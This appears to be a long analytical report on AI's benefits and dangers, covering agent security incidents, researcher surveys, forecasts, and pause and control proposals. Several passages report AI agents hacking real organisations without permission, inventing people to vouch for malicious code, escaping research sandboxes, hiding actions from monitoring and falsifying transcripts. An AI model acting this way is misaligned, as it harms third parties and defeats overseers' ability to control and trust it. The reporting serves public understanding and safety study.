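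Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real. This is weak evidence against the view that more capable models are always more dangerous, since a model that understands its situation better can also behave better. But the three models faced different tasks, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these cases.

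AISI had a similar accident later in July. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the internet on and the developers' filters against hacking off. In ten of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains. AISI's totals imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
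|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 acted without permission in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one agent's decision may have led to several of the nine cases. If the runs had been independent, the gap would be strong evidence that the models differ.

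An OpenAI agent bypassed controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. There was no sign that it had reached patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026).

### How far people were at fault

Human mistakes contributed to most of these accidents. OpenAI staff had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious this behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several other warnings. OpenAI had also left many of its usual protections off during the test. It later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT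 can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same exercises. If OpenAI's existing monitoring had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The companies made these estimates themselves, in hindsight. If they are roughly right, the danger depends at least as much on how people run a model as on how capable it is. Anthropic likewise considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude's aims.

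How much harm a human mistake does depends on how capable the model is. If someone accidentally connects a weak model to the internet, very little happens. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Misleading instructions also made the exercise look impossible in some of its runs, but in others the agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

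### The same skills in defence

Hacking skill also lets people find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a competition in which AI systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11.

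More capable models have found many more security flaws. Early in 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 22 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. In April it fixed another 271 that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The same improvement would have helped attackers. When Anthropic asked both models to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

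Useful and harmful ability rose together here, but the two increases can't be compared directly. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and a repair has a different value from an attack. Mozilla also had the advantage of using the model before the public could.

AI has also helped after attacks. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the 2025 espionage campaign. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Nobody has published a count of the attacks that AI has prevented, and one would be hard to make because a flaw fixed in time produces no incident to report.

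### What incident reports leave out

Reports of harm rarely include how often people used AI without harm. If incidents double in a year while use triples, total harm has probably grown, but each use has become a third less risky. Even a known rate can be hard to interpret. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of its runs and AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12, but neither figure estimates the risk in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained it.

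Companies also differ widely in how much they disclose about incidents. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents caused harm their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% identified the exact model. Researchers can't use the other 88% to test whether more capable models cause more harm, because they don't know exactly which models were involved.

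Other incidents never become public because nobody notices them. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into did not know until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Some dramatic claims, meanwhile, are impossible to check. The security consultant David Kennedy said on CNN that AI agents had stolen a company's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes, but he did not name the company, and nobody has independently verified his account (Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026)).

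Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-written summary and is dated 1 September, although the break-ins took place between April and July. Counting incidents by entry date would put these in the wrong month.

Even the investigation of the Hugging Face attack had large gaps. METR and Redwood concentrated on a single week because OpenAI had excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training from the inquiry. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents,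 including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

None of these reports attributes a mass-casualty event to AI. WDBO reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, but blocked research falls far short of an attack. The absence of a catastrophe is good evidence that AI does not cause one every year, but weak evidence against a lower annual risk. If the chance were 10% a year, three years would pass without a catastrophe about 73% of the time.

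Near misses can provide some of the missing information. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, it might be the last one people get. The attack is strong evidence that agents can escape their operators' control for days. But it ended in stolen data and credentials, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an escape would lead to deaths.

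## What surveys and forecasts show

People rely on expert judgement to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is and what AI will have done for science by 2040, because incident reports and trials can't answer these questions. The research project AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys, which ask AI researchers about both the benefits and the dangers.

### Whether the same people expect both

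AI Impacts asks researchers to imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 included 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of everyone who answered, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

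Hope and fear therefore often go together, but these figures don't show whether the people who expect the largest gains also expect the largest risks. The question makes this hard to tell because its five answers must add up to 100%. Someone who gives 90% to "extremely good" has at most 10% left for "extremely bad". Adding up what each person gives to the two extremes would be more informative. A researcher who answers 45% and 45% counts as evenly balanced, and so does one who answers 5% and 5%, even though the first thinks an extreme outcome is likely and the second expects AI to matter much less.

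A smaller survey gives more direct evidence. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of the 103 researchers questioned by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These shares total more than 100%, so at least one in nine respondents held both views.

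Some sceptics also link gains and risks. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could design a virus to wipe out humanity. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he says that such a design would probably fail, because otherwise drug design would be very easy. His argument is equally a reason to doubt that AI will suddenly produce many cures.

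### The spread behind the median

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

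Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023 the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled, while the mean rose by about an eighth. The doubling probably exaggerates the change, because many people answer in round numbers and a slight shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

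The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, which is to make the risk far smaller. That is reasonable advice about safety spending, but in Jones's models those two risks can lead to opposite decisions about whether to use the AI at all.

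Nine in ten researchers did not reply, so the sample could also be unrepresentative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. In 2023 it found similar response rates across most of the groups it compared, but it could not compare worried researchers with unworried ones.

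If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as other researchers, they would make up about a third of the field, even though they are half of the sample. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues and their staff are probably underrepresented.

Researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Researchers also disagreed about which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current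 one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In September 2026 several AI company employees published their own estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

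Hubinger's 10% is a more pessimistic claim than the survey's similar median, because he counted only extinction within ten years. The survey's question had no deadline and also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Other definitions set a much lower bar. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and counted outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. A single hurricane can cause financial losses above that threshold. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%.

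| Who | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power, no deadline | Median 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same question | Median between 40% and 60% |
| Hubinger | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| Panel of 272 experts | Catastrophic outcome from each of 24 risks by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of them |

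The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap. The question they were asked also specified that AI development would continue unimpeded. Without that condition, some people may give a low estimate only because they expect governments to step in, and their optimism would then be a poor argument against regulation.

According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, went further, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Her objection applies equally to promises of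 a century of progress that give no date for the arrival of powerful AI.

### How forecasts of progress have fared

AI Impacts also asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2061. Later surveys moved that date to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. If the early forecasts had been unbiased, the date should have been about as likely to move later as earlier. It moved earlier all three times, which suggests that researchers had underestimated progress.

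The dates also depend on the question. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, and the answer was 2098. Machines that did every task better than people could presumably do every job, so at least one of the two dates must be badly wrong. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. For an earlier survey, he combined both questions and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

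The Forecasting Research Institute collects specific predictions, which it can score later, from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). In its spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

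When the survey opened, AI could complete software tasks that take an expert an hour and a half, with 80% reliability. All three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. Experts expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. But if task length kept doubling every 4.2 months, the rate AISI had calculated, it would reach six hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours early in 2027. The trend may slow sharply, as the forecasters must have expected.

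They were also cautious about mathematics. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at least 81%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, the following year. Claude's share of the proof is debatable, and one surprise can't refute a forecast of 30%, but the experts clearly hadn't agreed that such a result was close.

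Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its effects. The median expert expects AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century", a very large effect but much smaller than a century of progress in a decade. It is too early to check that forecast. Even a perfect record of forecasting AI's performance on software tasks would not show that someone can estimate the chance of extinction, which has no past cases to learn from.

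Readers can also misunderstand a forecast. The institute originally reported that experts gave a "rapid" scenario of AI progress by 2030 a 23% probability. It corrected the wording after criticism, which is described in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say the rapid scenario matched reality most closely. If every expert were sure that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, the survey result would be 23% even though no expert expected rapid progress.

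### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a more aggressive forecast. In its tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI completes AI research projects lasting months, assuming that the length of task AI can handle keeps doubling about every three months. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

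If AI did all of the research on AI software, progress would keep accelerating only as long as r, which measures how strongly progress responds to extra research effort, stayed above one.

Their calculation uses an r of about 1.4. At first, software becomes twice as efficient every 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, AI progress is more than ten times as fast, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

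This result is very sensitive to r. With an r of 1.1, the same formula gives about five years instead of 17 months. The historical estimates behind the calculation come from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the plausible range extends well below one. Chan and colleagues say the estimates may be too high, because computing power was growing rapidly at the same time and may have caused some of the progress. Their calculation also leaves out shortages of chips and data. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed and, citing Cunningham and colleagues, accept that AI research has not yet reached the threshold for such an explosion.

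The 17-month figure applies only to AI research. Chan and colleagues say that even superhuman AI may not greatly speed up technology in general, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also expect the same event to bring forward medical cures and to make a loss of control more likely. Researchers at AI companies and outside critics of those companies have therefore jointly endorsed the view that benefits and dangers could arrive together, though this doesn't mean they agree on how likely that is.

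For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies were. Company researchers may know more because they see new models first, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies. The interviews can't separate these two explanations.

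### Experts and the public

The public expects less from AI than experts do. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. A later comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. The two surveys questioned different people, so the lower figures don't establish that opinion has worsened, though it may have.

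The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%.

The public fears AI despite having low expectations of progress. In October 2025 the pollster YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Many Americans evidently find AI useful today and dangerous in the long run, without expecting the enormous gains of the maximalist case. Their fear may come more from distrust of the people in charge of AI than from belief in its powers. "Somewhat likely" is also vague, and respondents who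 chose it may not have had a probability in mind.

### People with something to gain

AI companies profit if investors and customers believe AI will bring large benefits. Critics say that warnings of extinction are also advertising, because they make a product sound immensely powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his colleagues' fear of AI killing everyone "is not a marketing stunt". His resignation makes the advertising explanation less plausible in his case, although it also brought him worldwide attention.

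If a company would make a claim whether or not it was true, the claim is not evidence either way, and people have to judge it by other evidence. This applies to promised cures as much as to predicted disasters, so someone who dismisses a company's warnings as marketing can't consistently take its promises on trust.

The argument from interest therefore mainly weakens claims that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's rating of how much of its research Claude leads, or an employee's private estimate of the chance of doom. It hardly weakens the evidence from the Riemann proof, which anyone can run through a checker, or from the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face itself reported before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

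AI companies' self-interest can't explain why the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey, which probably underrepresents company staff, gave a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power. But university researchers have interests too, since excitement and alarm about AI can both attract funding. People who play down the danger also have interests. Andreessen, for instance, runs a firm that invests in AI companies.

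## Attempts to keep the gains and limit the risk

Supporters and critics of rapid AI progress would disagree much less if people could get the gains without the dangers. Most proposals for doing this try to change which technologies arrive first, how much AI can do alone, who may use it, or how fast it improves.

### Developing protection before people need it

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should pursue differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This approach depends on the order in which inventions arrive, so it can reduce risk even if nobody can prevent a dangerous one forever.

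Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend speeding up safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do; and substitutes, which provide a similar benefit at less risk. For AI, a method for detecting deception in a model would be a safety technology, and software that repairs security flaws would be a defensive one. A specialised drug-design system could be a substitute for a general-purpose model.

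Physical bottlenecks make it harder to control the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a method for engineering dangerous viruses is ten years away. Researchers need twelve years to perfect germ-killing lights, and builders need three more to install them, so people are exposed for five years. If AI makes both lines of research ten times faster but doesn't speed up installation, the virus method arrives after one year and the lights are in place after 4.2 years, which still leaves people exposed for more than three years. To close the gap, builders would have had to start two years before the AI arrived.

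Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his approach defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he favours defences that work without a central authority deciding who is trustworthy, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In 2025 he added an emergency brake, under which large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies. By withholding approval, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The approval would cover all such chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one company.

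Mozilla's use of Claude Mythos Preview to repair Firefox is a small example of this approach working, but it protected users only because Mozilla had the model before attackers did. People often can't tell in advance whether an invention will help attackers or defenders more. The approach is most convincing for things that can hardly hurt anyone, such as air filters and stockpiled masks, but those protect against only some of the dangers.

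### AI that advises instead of acting

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would allow systems that have one or two of these. AlphaFold, for instance, is extremely good at its task but can do nothing else and does not act on its own. He would enforce this restriction partly by capping computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

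Specialised systems have already improved weather forecasts and helped to design drugs, so some of the gains are possible without general agents. But many fields lack the data to train specialised systems.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a general AI that doesn't act autonomously. This "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would propose theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no goals of its own in the world. The paper is a research plan, so it can't show that such a system would perform as well as the agents companies already sell.

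The more time people spend directing and checking the AI, the less of the promised acceleration would remain. Suppose each step of a project takes a person an hour and an AI one minute. Without checks, the AI would work 60 times faster than the person. If someone spends five minutes checking each step before the next begins, the work goes only ten times faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth equation gives a rough idea of what that would mean for technology as a whole. If AI made every human researcher ten times as productive, ten years would produce roughly 35 years of progress. A hundredfold gain would produce roughly 80 years. Their conservative scenario, in which AI researchers multiply without needing people to direct them, gives more than 300 years. These figures don't account for the time slow experiments take, but they suggest that AI under close human direction could still speed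 up progress severalfold. The most extreme forecasts depend on AI that works without that direction.

The best objection is that people can easily turn an adviser into an agent. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, send back the result and repeat. Agents are also better at research because they can choose what to try next, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Companies that gave up this advantage would lose customers to those that didn't.

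Bengio and colleagues suggest that their system could also supervise agents by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the riskiest. This would preserve more speed, but false alarms could cancel that gain. Suppose agents propose a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the supervisor classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would block 99 dangerous actions and let one through, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless ones, which someone would have to separate from the dangerous ones.

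### Different safeguards for different users

Developers can also release one model with different safeguards to different users. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the version with stricter safeguards. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers. On 6 November OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to a headline alongside Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

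This approach can preserve nearly all of a model's value to a hospital or software company that doesn't need the restricted features. It works less well where honest users need the same features as attackers. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that limiting access for legitimate customers makes security harder. He added that open-weight models already have similar abilities and that criminals use versions with the safeguards removed.

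Mo's claim about similar abilities goes further than AISI's measurements, in which leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. But even by AISI's figures, restricted access gives defenders only a short head start. If they used the restricted model to fix a tenth of the remaining flaws in their software each month, they would have fixed 34% of the flaws by the time an open model caught up four months later, or 52% if it took seven. Restricted access therefore helps most when defenders use that time to fix flaws.

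The head start could also end early if someone stole the model. Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### The campaign to slow the frontier

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to develop international rules and technical means of slowing AI if the danger grew (Raymond, 2026, *OpenAI、自らAI開発を減速 「安全より競争」を止められるか*). People could support developing the ability to slow AI without believing that it was time to use it.

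Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time had come to slow AI development. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world. He compares studying their risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what goes wrong from current models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

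He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

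In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises that commitment but says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Without that access, outsiders can't tell whether a company has slowed down.

### What the pauses cost and achieved

| Company and start | What it paused or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
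| OpenAI, summer | One stage of training for models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August.

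The company used the time to better isolate its research systems and monitor more of what its models do. Staff are expected to stop an activity if an alert suggests a serious breach that they can't rule out within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. But it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause can't have held that model back for long.

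OpenAI's second training pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

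This is good evidence that even a short pause can make AI development safer, though most of it comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in the company's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

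Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and will wait longer if its security and alignment work has not progressed enough. Smaller research projects continue. The delay did not follow an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents it as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws Amodei wants. Mynavi News reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others are following. Yicai reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

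In a LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished the first stage of training some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages. Moving so many staff suggests that the change is more than scheduling, but nobody outside the company can tell how fast it would otherwise have gone. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

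These pauses are all much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every 4.2 months, a six-week delay in all progress postpones about a third of a doubling, while a year's delay postpones almost three. The financial cost of the pauses is unclear. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but it has not given a figure.

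### A speed limit and a ceiling

Amodei's second essay also proposes a law against recursive self-improvement without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security work.

For example, suppose the next model takes 180 days of research at the current pace. Research continues at that pace during the waiting period, and the new model speeds it up afterwards.

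| Waiting period | Research time if the new model doubles the pace | If it makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait makes research take 1.5 times as long in the first case and 5.5 times as long in the second. The rule therefore slows development only a little while AI speeds up research modestly, and slows it most when a runaway acceleration is most likely. It also gives people time to study each model before using it to build another. But a company could weaken the rule by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, unless the regulator counted them together.

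OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for a ceiling on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The ceiling could rise as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

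OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it in different ways. Later training can also make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI has not said what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

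### The American government's position

In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet leading models before their wide release, and several AI leaders had endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body to test them. No formal agreement to slow down existed, as Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The voluntary accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, so his administration supports checks on how companies build AI but not a slower pace. The administration has also set up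 a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei wants Congress to go much further. His proposed law would require companies to assess risks before training a leading model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Authorities could stop the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and calls for new restrictions are growing. Trump could still veto a bill.

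### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI could lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 7 million people die every six weeks. If AI will eventually prevent half of all deaths, and a six-week delay postpones that by the full six weeks, the delay would lead to about 3.6 million more deaths.

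That is an enormous loss, but it is equivalent to only about 0.04% of the people now alive. If each life counts equally, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. A two-year delay would have to lower it by about 0.75 points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that safety research works will find these conditions easy to meet, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that researchers would learn little from a delay, should oppose one.

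The calculation probably overstates the harm done by the pauses so far. Doctors and scientists can keep using existing models while a company waits to train the next one, and drug trials take years either way. A long halt that also stopped people from using AI in medicine would do much more harm.

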